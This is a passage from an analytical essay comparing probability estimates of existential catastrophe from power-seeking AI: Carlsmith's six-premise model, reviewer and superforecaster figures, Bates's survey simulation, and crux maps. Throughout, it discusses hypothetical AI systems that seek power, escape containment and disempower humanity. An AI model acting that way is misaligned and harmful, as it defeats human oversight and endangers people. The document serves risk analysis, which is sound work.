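The median of the twelve totals lies between 2% and 3.5%, close to Carlsmith's 5%. This only weakly supports his estimate, because the foundation chose the reviewers and they are not a sample of any wider group.

Three reviewers did not give a probability for every premise. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered a three-step version from Carlsmith's appendix instead of the six premises. Anonymous 2, an academic computer scientist, gave no number for alignment difficulty, and the philosopher David Wallace gave none for catastrophe. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023), which put the reviewers' answers into modelling software, attributes such omissions to reluctance to accept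 Carlsmith's decomposition. That explanation fits Soares better than Wallace, who gave numbers for the other five premises.

### Which premises separate the reviewers

Among the nine complete sets, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has the highest product and the philosopher David Thorstad the lowest. Kokotajlo's is about two million times Thorstad's. For alignment difficulty, the ratio between the two men is 75% ÷ 0.1%, or 750, so its share of the gap on a log scale is

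log 750 ÷ log 1,975,000 = 46%.

Neither Carlsmith nor the reviewers made this calculation, which uses only their published probabilities. The table also compares Kokotajlo with Ben Garfinkel, whose probabilities have the second-lowest product.

| Premise | Kokotajlo ÷ Thorstad | Share of log gap | Kokotajlo ÷ Garfinkel | Share of log gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Timelines | 1.03 | 0% | 2.6 | 20% |
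| Incentives | 4.5 | 10% | 1.1 | 3% |
| Alignment difficulty | 750 | 46% | 5 | 34% |
| High-impact failures | 3 | 8% | 1.8 | 13% |
| Disempowerment | 190 | 36% | 3.2 | 25% |
| Catastrophe | 1 | 0% | 1.3 | 6% |
| All six | 1,975,000 | 100% | 108 | 100% |

Kokotajlo and Thorstad nearly agree about when APS systems will be possible, and they fully agree that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Almost all of their disagreement is about the four premises between these two.

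To cover a whole group, an analyst can split the variance of the reviewers' log totals. The share of a premise *x* is

Cov(log *x*, log *P*) ÷ Var(log *P*).

A premise's share is large when reviewers differ widely about it and those who give it a high probability also have high totals. For the nine complete sets, alignment difficulty has a share of 48% and disempowerment 36%, but these figures mostly reflect how far Thorstad is from everyone else. Without him, disempowerment and alignment difficulty have 25% each, timelines 20%, high-impact failures 17%, catastrophe 11% and incentives 2%. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment have the largest shares either way, but the smaller group also has a real dispute about timelines that is obscured when Thorstad is included.

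The incentives premise has a low share partly because reviewers who gave it higher probabilities did not consistently reach higher totals. Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel gave it 80% and still ended below 1%, while Nanda gave it 50% and ended at 9%. The reviewers agreed most on the catastrophe premise, which seven of the nine put at 75% or more. Aschenbrenner gave it the lowest probability, 50%, arguing that the AI systems' values would probably be only slightly wrong and might even be better than human ones.

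The written objections help explain the two largest disagreements. On alignment difficulty, Garfinkel thought developers might easily select for systems that don't seek power, and Thorstad wanted a stronger argument that capable systems would seek power at all. On disempowerment, Aschenbrenner expected correction to be fairly easy because of competition among many actors, computer security and help from other AI systems, but Kokotajlo doubted that civilisation would respond well enough.

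Soares's answers fit only the three-step version, where he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, compared with Carlsmith's 65%, 35% and 20%. The last step, from misaligned systems to catastrophe, accounts for 55% of the gap between their overall estimates on a log scale. Soares argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that dangerous abilities can arrive suddenly. For example, he says, an AI system that is 90% of the way to designing working nanomachines doesn't have 90% of their effect. Carlsmith replied that the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and then improved gradually.

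Gradual progress would bring smaller failures first, which would serve as warnings. This dispute therefore affects the premises about both high-impact failures and disempowerment, but it has no premise of its own. Another reviewer, Neel Nanda, suggested making warning shots an explicit, separate variable, for this reason or a similar one.

Some of the apparent disagreement may come from wording. Soares said he used his own, broader concept of dangerous AI instead of Carlsmith's definition. Garfinkel and Thorstad both asked for a clearer account of planning.

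### Superforecasters on the same premises

The FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker tied to a cryptocurrency exchange, began another round of reviews in 2022. When FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over the funding and recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment. The company organises forecasts by "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Twenty-one of them reviewed the report and made forecasts independently. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a shared platform, where the reviewers could challenge one another and revise their forecasts, and other superforecasters could add their own. The final round was in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the median of everyone's last forecast.

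| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Superforecasters ÷ Carlsmith |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 1.23 |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 1.13 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 1.45 |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 0.38 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.13 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 0.42 |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | 0.04 |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about everything up to deployment. Their medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. But they were far more confident that people would prevent or contain the damage, and their medians for the last three premises multiply to 1/49 of his figure. If they had adopted his numbers for the first three premises, their overall estimate would have fallen to 0.1%, doubling the ratio of his overall estimate to theirs.

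The superforecasters also departed from the reviewers' near-agreement on the last premise. Carlsmith regards that premise as largely a matter of ethics, so he had less reason to defer to people chosen for their forecasting. The distinction is reasonable but resolves little of the disagreement, because replacing the superforecasters' 40% with his 95% raises the product of their estimates only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

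Carlsmith moved only a little towards the superforecasters' view. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, he was unsure how much to trust their record on such long-term questions, and he already knew that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 but only a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by then. The two terms have different definitions, so both forecasts can be right, but Carlsmith left open whether the difference justifies so wide a gap. One superforecaster gave separate forecasts for two definitions of "strategic awareness".

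### Does multiplying six steps make the answer too low?

Critics say that arguments like Carlsmith's commit the multiple-stage fallacy. One version of the complaint is that people estimating the probability of each premise don't fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. Suppose a society is equally likely to be good or bad at managing new technology, and that four things must go wrong for a catastrophe. Each has a 20% chance of going wrong in a good society and an 80% chance in a bad one, independently of the others. Considered alone, each has a 50% chance of going wrong, and multiplying the four probabilities gives 6%. But each failure is evidence that the society is bad, so the correct conditional probabilities are 50%, 68%, 76% and 79%, and their product is 21%.

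Something similar should happen in Carlsmith's model. He expected warning shots before any trillion-dollar failure, so a world that suffers such a failure has probably already ignored some warnings, which should raise the probability of disempowerment. But the probability could fall if a disaster of that size finally provokes a strong response. The superforecasters' median of 5% could reflect a belief in such a response or a failure to condition on the earlier premises, and it is impossible to tell which from the median alone.

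People may also avoid probabilities near 100%. Someone who is certain of every premise but never writes down more than 90% will get 53% from six premises and 73% from three. The number of premises is partly a choice, since Soares used three, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) sets out the argument in four, and *A Model-based Approach* lists seven conditions.

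There is some direct evidence of a downward bias. In a comment under the published reviews, Garfinkel wrote that his 0.4% surprised him and that he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but he stated a total of 65% and gave the fallacy as a reason for the difference. These gaps, of about five times and one and a half times, matter to each man's estimate, but a bias of that size cannot explain a range that spans a factor of millions.

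The superforecasters gave a median of 1% when they forecast the whole argument, compared with 0.2% from multiplying their medians for each premise. This gap doesn't necessarily show the same bias, because medians do not multiply in the way that one person's probabilities do. Suppose three people give two premises 20% and 90%, 90% and 20%, and 20% and 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, so the medians multiply to 4%. The three people's own totals are 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%, even though everyone multiplied correctly. Good Judgment ran a better test by asking each superforecaster whether multiplying gave a different answer from a direct estimate.

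Carlsmith acknowledged the problem in the original report, but replied that a short argument can hide how many things have to happen, and that some outcomes do require many conditions. His three-step version gives 65% × 35% × 20%, or about 5% again. This is only weak evidence against a bias, because he had grown used to the six premises and deliberately made his answers consistent. A stronger test would randomly assign forecasters to the long or short version.

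Soares has a deeper objection to the structure, because he thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. A person who lists six requirements for survival and gives each 80% gets a 26% chance of survival and a 74% chance of catastrophe. Turning every premise into its opposite doesn't change the arithmetic if the probabilities stay consistent, but people's reluctance to give extreme answers now raises the risk estimate. *A Model-based Approach* gives the opposing case, that humanity has survived earlier threats by muddling through without meeting a fixed list of requirements. Which structure is better depends on how many independent ways there are to prevent a takeover, and the reviewers disagree about that too.

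### Catastrophes that bypass a premise

A catastrophe can also happen when one of the premises is false. Carlsmith notes that developers might deploy a dangerous system by accident even if it does not look attractive, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. AI systems that fall short of his APS definition might seek power too. The product of his six probabilities is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and he suggested adding a percentage point or two. The model also leaves out catastrophes without AI power-seeking, such as AI giving too much power to the wrong people. The forecaster Eli Lifland put the six-premise risk at 30% and the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35% to 40%.

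Adding one percentage point for catastrophes that bypass the premises would hardly change Lifland's estimate, but it would more than triple Garfinkel's. Adding even 0.1 percentage points would multiply Thorstad's estimate by more than 4,000. When an estimate from this model is low enough, it depends mainly on what the model leaves out, and debating the six premises further will not improve it.

### Using the numbers today

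Ten of the twelve reviews date from 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and the superforecasters finished in May 2023. Later progress in AI affects the timelines premise most, and readers can update that premise without asking the reviewers again. Dividing each product by the probability assigned to timelines gives the risk if APS systems do become feasible by 2070. Wallace's figure rises from 1.7% to 17%, Aschenbrenner's from 0.5% to 2%, Carlsmith's from 5% to 8% and Kokotajlo's from 44% to 57%.

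This treats arrivals in 2030 and 2069 as the same event, although the date may affect the later premises. Soares told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if artificial general intelligence came after 2070. Anyone who shares that view and expects an early arrival has reason to assign higher probabilities to alignment difficulty and disempowerment.

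## What uncertainty about each premise does to the total

Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a single probability, although he called the numbers unstable. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), an essay by the health economist Alex Bates (Froolow online), replaces each number with a range of survey answers. The average answers multiply to a risk of 18.7%, but the essay's headline estimate is 1.6%. Most of the gap comes from the kind of average Bates used, and the gap doesn't show that a catastrophe is less likely than 18.7%.

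### Drawing forecasts from a survey

Bates wrote the essay for a contest in which the FTX Future Fund invited challenges to its views on AI. The fund put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), and gave 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to change its plans. Carlsmith's premises did not quite match the fund's question, so Bates took the invention of AGI as given and added a premise to separate loss of control from deliberate misuse. Bates then surveyed readers of online forums about AI risk. Forty-two people answered, of whom 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert.

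| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Average of all 42 | Average of 14 experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| There are strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AGI is much harder to build than misaligned AGI that looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
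| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Direct estimate of the whole risk | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Bates then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied in 2018 to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of alien civilisations when plausible estimates suggest there should be many. A computer picks one respondent's answer to the first premise at random, picks again for each of the other five premises, and multiplies the six answers to get an imaginary forecaster's total. Bates repeated this 5,000 times.

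About 51% of the simulated totals were below 3%, while about 5% were at 50% or higher. The headline figure of 1.6% is their geometric mean. To find the geometric mean of 5,000 numbers, one multiplies them all together and takes the 5,000th root. (Bates's computer refused to do this, so the 1.6% is a close approximation, calculated from odds and converted back into a probability.)

Low totals are common because a total is high only if every premise gets a high probability. If one premise gets a low probability, high probabilities for the others cannot make up for it. Suppose a forecaster gives four premises 60% and a fifth 10%. The product is about 1.3%, and adding a sixth premise at 100% would not raise it.

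Bates also used a version of Monte Carlo filtering, comparing the answers that produced "safe" totals (below 3%) with those that produced "dangerous" ones (above 35%). The premises about deliberate misuse and about AGI disempowering humanity best separated the two groups. Bates recommended more research on the second, which is about whether people could contain a misaligned system.

Containment also accounts for most of the difference between the self-described experts and the whole sample. Its share is 62% on a log scale, and the misuse premise accounts for another 23%. Bates overstated containment's share in thinking it drove almost all of the difference.

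### What the checks covered

To test whether the result depended on the survey or on a mistake in the method, Bates ran the simulation again with several changes.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Use only the 14 experts | 35% to 40% of totals fall below 3%, instead of about half |
| Use the answers of Carlsmith and his reviewers, with their odds multiplied by 1.5 and AGI certain to arrive | Again 35% to 40% |
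| Use the same answers without adjusting them | Low totals are still much more common than high ones |
| Move each of Carlsmith's own answers by at most 1% | The totals stay close to his single estimate |
| Merge some premises, leaving four | Fewer totals are extremely low, but the geometric mean hardly changes |

These checks are good evidence that wide disagreement about the premises produces many low totals, whichever survey supplies the answers. They provide much less evidence about the effects of two choices Bates made in every run, which were to summarise the totals with a geometric mean and to draw each answer independently. Independent draws allow an imaginary forecaster to combine an optimist's answer on alignment with a pessimist's on containment. Only the version with merged premises relaxes this independence, by keeping each person's answers to those premises together. Bates acknowledged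 that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters" and did not have a fix.

Survey respondents understood "alignment" in different ways, and some said a single number could not express their view. Bates also changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%, so an answer of 99.9% counted as more certain than an answer of 100%. Better questions would change the numbers, but they would not settle which average to use.

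### Why the median falls and the mean stays put

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* reproduces Bates's effect and explains it. It presents an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument in Analytica, a program that draws a model as a diagram of linked variables and calculates the results. Users can enter their own six probabilities or select a reviewer's, then choose how much second-order uncertainty to add, meaning uncertainty about what probability to assign. With Carlsmith's numbers and no added uncertainty, the risk is 5%. As the uncertainty grows, the median falls to about 0.75%, but the mean barely changes.

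Suppose a catastrophe requires two premises to be true, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. If the two probabilities are independent, the four combinations of values are equally likely.

| First premise | Second premise | Risk |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |

The median risk is 5% and the mean is 9%. Someone who ignored the uncertainty and gave each premise its average of 0.3 would also get 9%. Uncertainty therefore lowers the median from 9% to 5%, but the single case of 25% keeps the mean at 9%. The geometric mean is also 5% here, which is why Bates's summary falls along with the median.

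The general rule is

E[*xy*] = E[*x*] × E[*y*] + cov(*x*, *y*),

where E is the mean and cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Independent quantities have a covariance of zero, so the mean of their product equals the product of their means, however uncertain each one is. The same holds for six premises that are all independent.

Bates's simulation should therefore have had a mean close to 18.7%, the product of the average answers. Bates describes the simple average as "perhaps around 15%", and a later study by Bates, based on the same survey, starts from about 10%. These figures are hard to reconcile, but all are at least six times the headline estimate.

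The mean of the total falls slightly in the Analytica model because of how the model adds uncertainty. It holds the median of each premise fixed and spreads the log odds around it in a bell curve. This pulls each premise's mean towards 50%, which lowers the four of Carlsmith's six premises that started above 50% and raises the other two. If the model held the mean of each premise fixed instead, the mean of the total would not change.

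*A Model-based Approach* also claims that uncertainty lowers the median of a product whatever the shape of the distributions, which is too strong. Suppose each of two premises has a probability of 0.9 nine times out of ten and 0.1 otherwise. The mean of the product is 0.82 × 0.82, or 67%, but the median is 81%. The median falls below the mean when high totals are rare and extreme, as they are in Bates's results, but premises that are usually near certain and occasionally very doubtful can push the median above the mean.

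### When the premises rise and fall together

If the two premises with probabilities of 0.1 or 0.5 always take the same value, perhaps because both depend on how fast AI progresses, the risk is either 1% or 25%, with a mean of 13%. This mean is four percentage points higher than if the probabilities varied independently, and the difference is their covariance. Whether uncertainty raises the mean or leaves it unchanged therefore depends on whether the premises share a cause.

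A forecaster who avoids the multiple-stage fallacy gets the same answer without using distributions. If the first premise turns out true, the high-risk case becomes more likely, which raises the chance of the second premise from 30% to 43%. The chance that both are true is therefore 30% × 43%, which is 13%.

Nine of Carlsmith's reviewers gave complete sets of answers. Averaging their answers to each premise and multiplying the averages gives 5.6%, while multiplying each reviewer's own answers first and then averaging the nine totals gives 11.2%. The second figure is twice as high because the most worried reviewers, Kokotajlo and Lifland, gave high answers to almost every premise. A simulation that mixes answers from different people loses this pattern. Nine people are too few to estimate how strong the correlation is in general, but their answers show that assuming independence can distort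 the total.

Forecasters made by mixing different people's answers may not represent anyone's opinion. Someone who thinks alignment is hard may have related reasons for giving containment a high or low probability, and a random draw from another person's answers ignores those reasons. An analyst who has complete sets of answers can avoid this problem by keeping each set together, but this gives only one total per person.

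### Which reviewers' figure is which

*A Model-based Approach* gives several figures for the reviewers' views. They look inconsistent until one ties each to the settings that produced it.

| Probabilities at the centre | Uncertainty around them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' answers | None | A median of 9.15% |
| Median answer to each premise | Fitted to the reviewers' spread | 10% of experts above 17%, and 5% above 27% |
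| Median answers of the selected reviewers, in a later plot | Fitted to the reviewers' spread | Half of experts below 1%, and 10% above 15% |
| Carlsmith's own answers | Increasing, by the same amount for every premise | A median falling from 5% to 0.75% |

The difference between 17% and 15% is small. It could come from randomness in the simulations that produced both figures, or from a different selection of reviewers, since users can change which ones the model includes.

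The article describes 9.15% as the median among the reviewers, but the median total of the nine complete sets is only 3.5%. Multiplying the median answers to each premise gives 9.6%, which is much closer. The 9.15% is therefore probably the total for a hypothetical reviewer who gives the median answer to every premise, and no actual reviewer's total has to be near it.

The "experts" in the two middle rows are imaginary too. The model fits a separate curve to the answers for each premise and draws from the curves independently. Half of these imaginary experts have a total below 1%, but only four of the twelve real reviewers gave one that low. Only 10% have a total above 15%, compared with three of the twelve reviewers. The fitted curves are useful for exploring how uncertainty affects the total, but the reviewers' stated totals are a better record of what they thought.

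### When one failure is enough

Carlsmith's argument is conjunctive, so a catastrophe requires every premise to be true. Others, including Soares, think survival has many requirements, so any one of several failures can cause a catastrophe. In this disjunctive model, uncertainty has the opposite effect on the median from the one it has in a conjunctive model.

Suppose humanity needs two independent safeguards, and each holds with a probability of either 0.5 or 0.9. Humanity survives only if both hold.

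| First safeguard | Second safeguard | Both hold | Risk |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 45% | 55% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 45% | 55% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 81% | 19% |

The mean risk is 51%, the same as an analyst would get by giving each safeguard its average of 0.7, but the median is 55%. The probability of each failure is still either 0.1 or 0.5, as in the example with two premises, but one failure is now enough, so adding uncertainty makes the typical case look more dangerous.

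Correlation also has the opposite effect when one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. If both safeguards are always equally strong, the risk is either 75% or 19%, and the mean falls from 51% to 47%. A shared cause makes the failures more likely to happen together, which raises the risk if a catastrophe requires both but lowers it if either is enough.

The total probability of catastrophe depends on whether any one safeguard would be enough to prevent it or whether all of them are needed. Merely negating Carlsmith's premises does not change that total.

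A person who is unsure which structure is right can give weight to both. With a 90% weight on the model that needs two failures and 10% on the model that needs one, the mean risk is

0.9 × 9% + 0.1 × 51% = 13.2%.

This modest doubt about the structure raises the estimated risk as much as perfect correlation between the premises did. People who discussed the Analytica model at a workshop thought that Carlsmith's structure leans towards optimism, but they wanted to balance it with one that leans towards pessimism rather than replace it.

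*A Model-based Approach* partly allows for the possibility that Carlsmith's argument has the wrong structure by letting users combine it with "outside views", which compare AI risk with other cases instead of tracing its causes. Two of these cases are past predictions of catastrophe, many of which failed despite detailed arguments, and humans' displacement of other species. The first comparison favors a lower estimate of risk and the second a higher one, so their combined effect depends largely on the user's weights. The workshop participants suggested giving the outside views as much weight as Carlsmith's argument, more than the model gives them by default.

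### Choosing between a median and a mean

The median is the right summary for questions about a typical case, such as what the middle forecaster in a survey believes or which risk estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. If the question is whether the true risk is probably below 3%, the relevant figure is the share of the distribution below 3%, and the mean may be misleading.

The Fermi paradox is a question of this type. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* quotes an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God flips a coin and creates either ten billion alien civilisations or none. The mean is five billion, but the chance of an empty universe is one half. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord wanted to know the probability that there is no other civilisation, which depends on the low end of the distribution. Uncertainty about the factors makes very low numbers of civilisations more likely, and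 therefore an empty universe more likely.

The probability of an AI catastrophe is different because each point in the distribution is already a probability. The overall chance of catastrophe is the average of those probabilities. If 10,000 worlds were divided equally among the four cases, with risks of 1%, 5%, 5% and 25%, an average of 900 would have a catastrophe. That matches the mean risk of 9%, whereas the median of 5% would give 500. An insurer who used the median to set a price of 6 units for cover worth 100 would lose an average of 3 units per contract.

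The geometric mean of odds can also understate the probability. Suppose a fair coin decides between two urns, one in which 1% of the balls are red and one in which 50% are. The chance of drawing a red ball is 25.5%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. There are reasonable arguments for using geometric means to combine different people's forecasts of the same event, but the case is much weaker when someone has a distribution over how high the risk is and wants a single probability from it.

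Geometric means are also very sensitive to extremely low answers, so one person's confidence that the risk is tiny can dominate a summary of nine people's views. Among the nine reviewers with complete sets of answers, including Thorstad lowers the risk implied by the geometric mean of the odds from 5.2% to 1.3%. Including him lowers the ordinary mean only from 12.6% to 11.2%.

The mean is usually the right figure for decisions, at least when the decision-maker cares about expected loss. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, a safeguard that eliminates the risk costs 6, and the risk is again 1%, 5%, 5% or 25%. The expected loss without the safeguard is 9 units, so the safeguard is worth buying. Someone who relied on the median of 5% would decline it. Earthquake hazard analysts face a similar choice between mean and median.

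The rest of the distribution still matters if there is time to learn more. Finding out which of the four cases applies would be worth 1.75 units here, because a government that knew would buy the safeguard only when the risk was 25%. For this kind of reason, Bates's main advice to funders is to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, and to prepare a strategy for each possibility. That advice holds even if one rejects the 1.6% figure. Bates accepted that the fund might prefer a different average and cared more about getting it to look at whole distributions.

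### Changing the model instead of its inputs

In a second study, for a contest run by Open Philanthropy in 2023, Bates changed the structure of the model. Carlsmith's six premises include no dates beyond the 2070 deadline, so they can't be used to work out whether the alignment problem would be solved in time. Bates modelled this as a race between three processes: AI passing through Carlsmith's steps towards a catastrophe, researchers working towards a complete solution to alignment, and something unrelated to AI, such as a pandemic or a totalitarian world government, ending the race early. Whichever finishes first determines the outcome.

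The dates came from the same 2022 survey. The median respondent expected an AI catastrophe, if there was one, between 2054 and 2057, and a solution to alignment in 2060. In a model that used only those medians, the solution would always arrive a few years too late. But about a fifth of the respondents expected the solution first. When Bates drew dates at random from the answers, the solution sometimes came before the catastrophe.

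Adding the race and its dates lowered the estimated risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI from 9.8% to 6.7%. Bates fixed the probabilities of the steps at their averages in both versions, so changes in those probabilities did not cause the fall.

The change is comparable to the effect of a serious disagreement about a premise. To reduce the product from 9.8% to 6.7% by changing one input, an analyst would have to multiply that input by 0.68. For the containment premise, that would mean lowering the average answer from 57% to 39%. Neither debating the probabilities nor drawing a tornado diagram of the original model would reveal the effect of the race, because none of the six premises is about which event comes first.

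The date AGI is invented is another crux. In Bates's model, moving it from 2024 to 2070 roughly halves the risk, because researchers have longer to solve alignment.

The new structure is not necessarily better. Bates used a demanding definition of a solution to alignment, a single event that removes the risk completely, but real progress may come in stages. Some of the probability also moved to other catastrophes, so the total risk to humanity did not fall by the full 3.1 points. And respondents may have already allowed for a timely solution when they estimated how likely AI was to escape control, in which case the race counts that possibility twice.

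Other structural changes would raise the risk. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* notes that Carlsmith's model effectively considers one AGI, even though containing one system does not guarantee that people will contain the next. If three systems each brought an independent 9.8% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − (1 − 0.098)³ = 27%.

If the three systems would all succeed or fail together, the estimate would stay at 9.8%. The choice of model structure and the assumption about correlation can therefore change the result more than replacing single probabilities with distributions, which on its own does not change the mean.

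### Recording ignorance separately

Second-order distributions still express everything in probabilities. In a May 2026 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn proposes separating what the evidence supports from what nobody knows. Suppose someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The evidence shows that at least one of the six sides has a star and that at most four do. Someone who assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones will put the probability of rolling a star at one third.

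Lohn uses the terms Belief and Plausibility for the two limits. Both come from a triplet [*C*, *N*, *I*], in which *C* is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, *N* is certainty that it will not, and *I* is ignorance. The three numbers add up to one, and

- Belief = *C*
- Plausibility = 1 − *N*, which equals *C* + *I*
- probability = *C* ÷ (*C* + *N*).

For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

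Two experts can give the same probability with very different triplets, and a policymaker who hears only the probability cannot tell them apart. An expert with [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to have all the relevant evidence and puts the risk at 25%. An expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] also gives a probability of 25%, but has almost no evidence either way. The first expert's Plausibility is 25%, and the second's is 99.7%.

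Experts can also agree about the evidence for a catastrophe while giving very different probabilities. In the 2023 study of sceptics and concerned participants, the sceptics' median was 0.1% and the concerned participants' was 25%. Lohn shows that the triplets [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] would produce these two probabilities with the same Belief, 0.0005. The two groups would then disagree only about the case against catastrophe and how much remains unknown. Nobody asked the participants the questions needed to check this, and Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest different Beliefs.

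Combining experts' judgments is harder. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. The analyst first has to decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, certainty that there will be no catastrophe, or a mixture of the two. The analyst then needs a rule for handling conflict between one expert's certainty of a catastrophe and the other's certainty that there will be none.

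If both experts put all their remaining weight on no catastrophe, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0].

| What the analyst assumes | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
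|---|---|---:|---:|
| The remainders are ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| The remainders are certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The remainders are certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| As above, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| As above, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| As above, and both experts used the same evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

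The first five rows treat the experts as independent sources. Logarithmic pooling takes a geometric mean of each part of the experts' triplets, which gives a compromise between people who interpreted the same evidence differently. It probably suits AI risk best, because experts there have mostly read the same arguments.

Dempster's 4.2% is lower than either expert's figure because the rule treats both figures as evidence against a catastrophe. That makes sense only if the starting probability was around 50%. If both experts had instead started at 1%, and independent evidence had raised one to 15% and the other to 20%, ordinary probability theory would give a combined risk of 81%. An analyst who uses Dempster's rule on stated probabilities needs to know what the experts believed before they saw the evidence.

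Lohn admits that the rules can give strange and conflicting results, and that experts have had more practice at estimating probabilities than Beliefs. The brief recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. This is a sensible use of the method. The answers would fit easily into the evidence field of a registry, and they might show that two people who give the same probability disagree about how much is known.

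The probability is worth keeping alongside Belief and Plausibility because it helps with decisions. Suppose again that a safeguard costs 6 units and prevents a loss of 100. For the expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], Belief and Plausibility imply an expected loss of between 0.1 and 99.7 units, which gives the government no reason to choose either option. But the government must still choose, and if it declines the safeguard to save money, it is acting as if the risk were below 6%. Converting the triplet into a probability gives 25%, which is high enough to justify the safeguard, but that number is based on very little evidence. Raising *N* from 0.003 to 0.02 would cut the probability to 4.8% and reverse the decision, even though ignorance would still be almost 98%.

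Ordinary probability can represent the difference between the two experts in another way. One person might be sure that the risk is 25%, while another thinks it is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. Both should buy the safeguard if they have to choose today. If they can investigate first, the second person has a 50% chance of learning that the risk is only 1% and saving 5 units, so the answer is worth 2.5 units to the second person and nothing to the first. Lohn objects that analysts can rarely justify the exact shape of such a distribution. They can rarely justify an ignorance score of 0.996 either, and the distribution at least shows how much the government should pay to find out more.

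## Maps and public lists of AI cruxes

Carlsmith's model has no place to record his dispute with Soares about whether dangerous abilities would arrive suddenly. In a map of cruxes, each disputed assumption has its own box, and arrows show which other judgements depend on it.

### From a diagram to a model

In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a diagram of the main hypotheses in debates about AI alignment. It showed which beliefs affected which others, but not by how much, because it had no probabilities.

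The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) set out to expand the diagram and make it usable for calculations. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes a map that draws on a literature review and discussions with experts. The map covers high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is roughly human-level AI, and its modules fall into four groups.

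| Group | Modules | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Hardware, neuroscience, AI progress, the race to build HLMI, analogies with cases such as human evolution | What could make HLMI possible, and when |
| Development | Paths to HLMI, takeoff, mesa-optimization | How HLMI arrives, how fast it improves, and whether trained models develop objectives of their own |
| Prevention | Outer alignment, inner alignment, foundational research, correction along the way | Whether people can align HLMI in advance or fix it as they go |
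| Outcomes | Catastrophically misaligned HLMI, loss of control | How a catastrophe happens |

Outer alignment means training a system on an objective that matches what people want, and inner alignment means getting the trained system to pursue that objective. Humanity loses power in both "catastrophically misaligned HLMI" and "loss of control". In the first, one system or a coalition gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. The second also covers gradual failures in which nobody gains such an advantage.

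Each module contains ovals for individual hypotheses and quantities, and small squares that combine them with AND, OR or NOT. An arrow means that information about one item should change the probability of another, even if the first does not cause the second. For example, human evolution does not affect how fast AI will improve, but someone who thinks the two processes are similar can use evolution to predict AI progress.

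The arrows cannot form a loop, which keeps the calculation manageable but makes feedback awkward to represent. If an AI accident leads to regulation, and regulation changes the chance of another accident, the modeller needs separate boxes for accidents before and after the regulation.

### Following one crux to a catastrophe

One of the project's examples starts with whether HLMI will be agentive, meaning that it pursues goals. The answer affects whether HLMI would try to modify itself or design a successor. Whether it could succeed is a separate dispute. Both answers affect the chance of a very fast takeoff, which affects the chance of a catastrophe.

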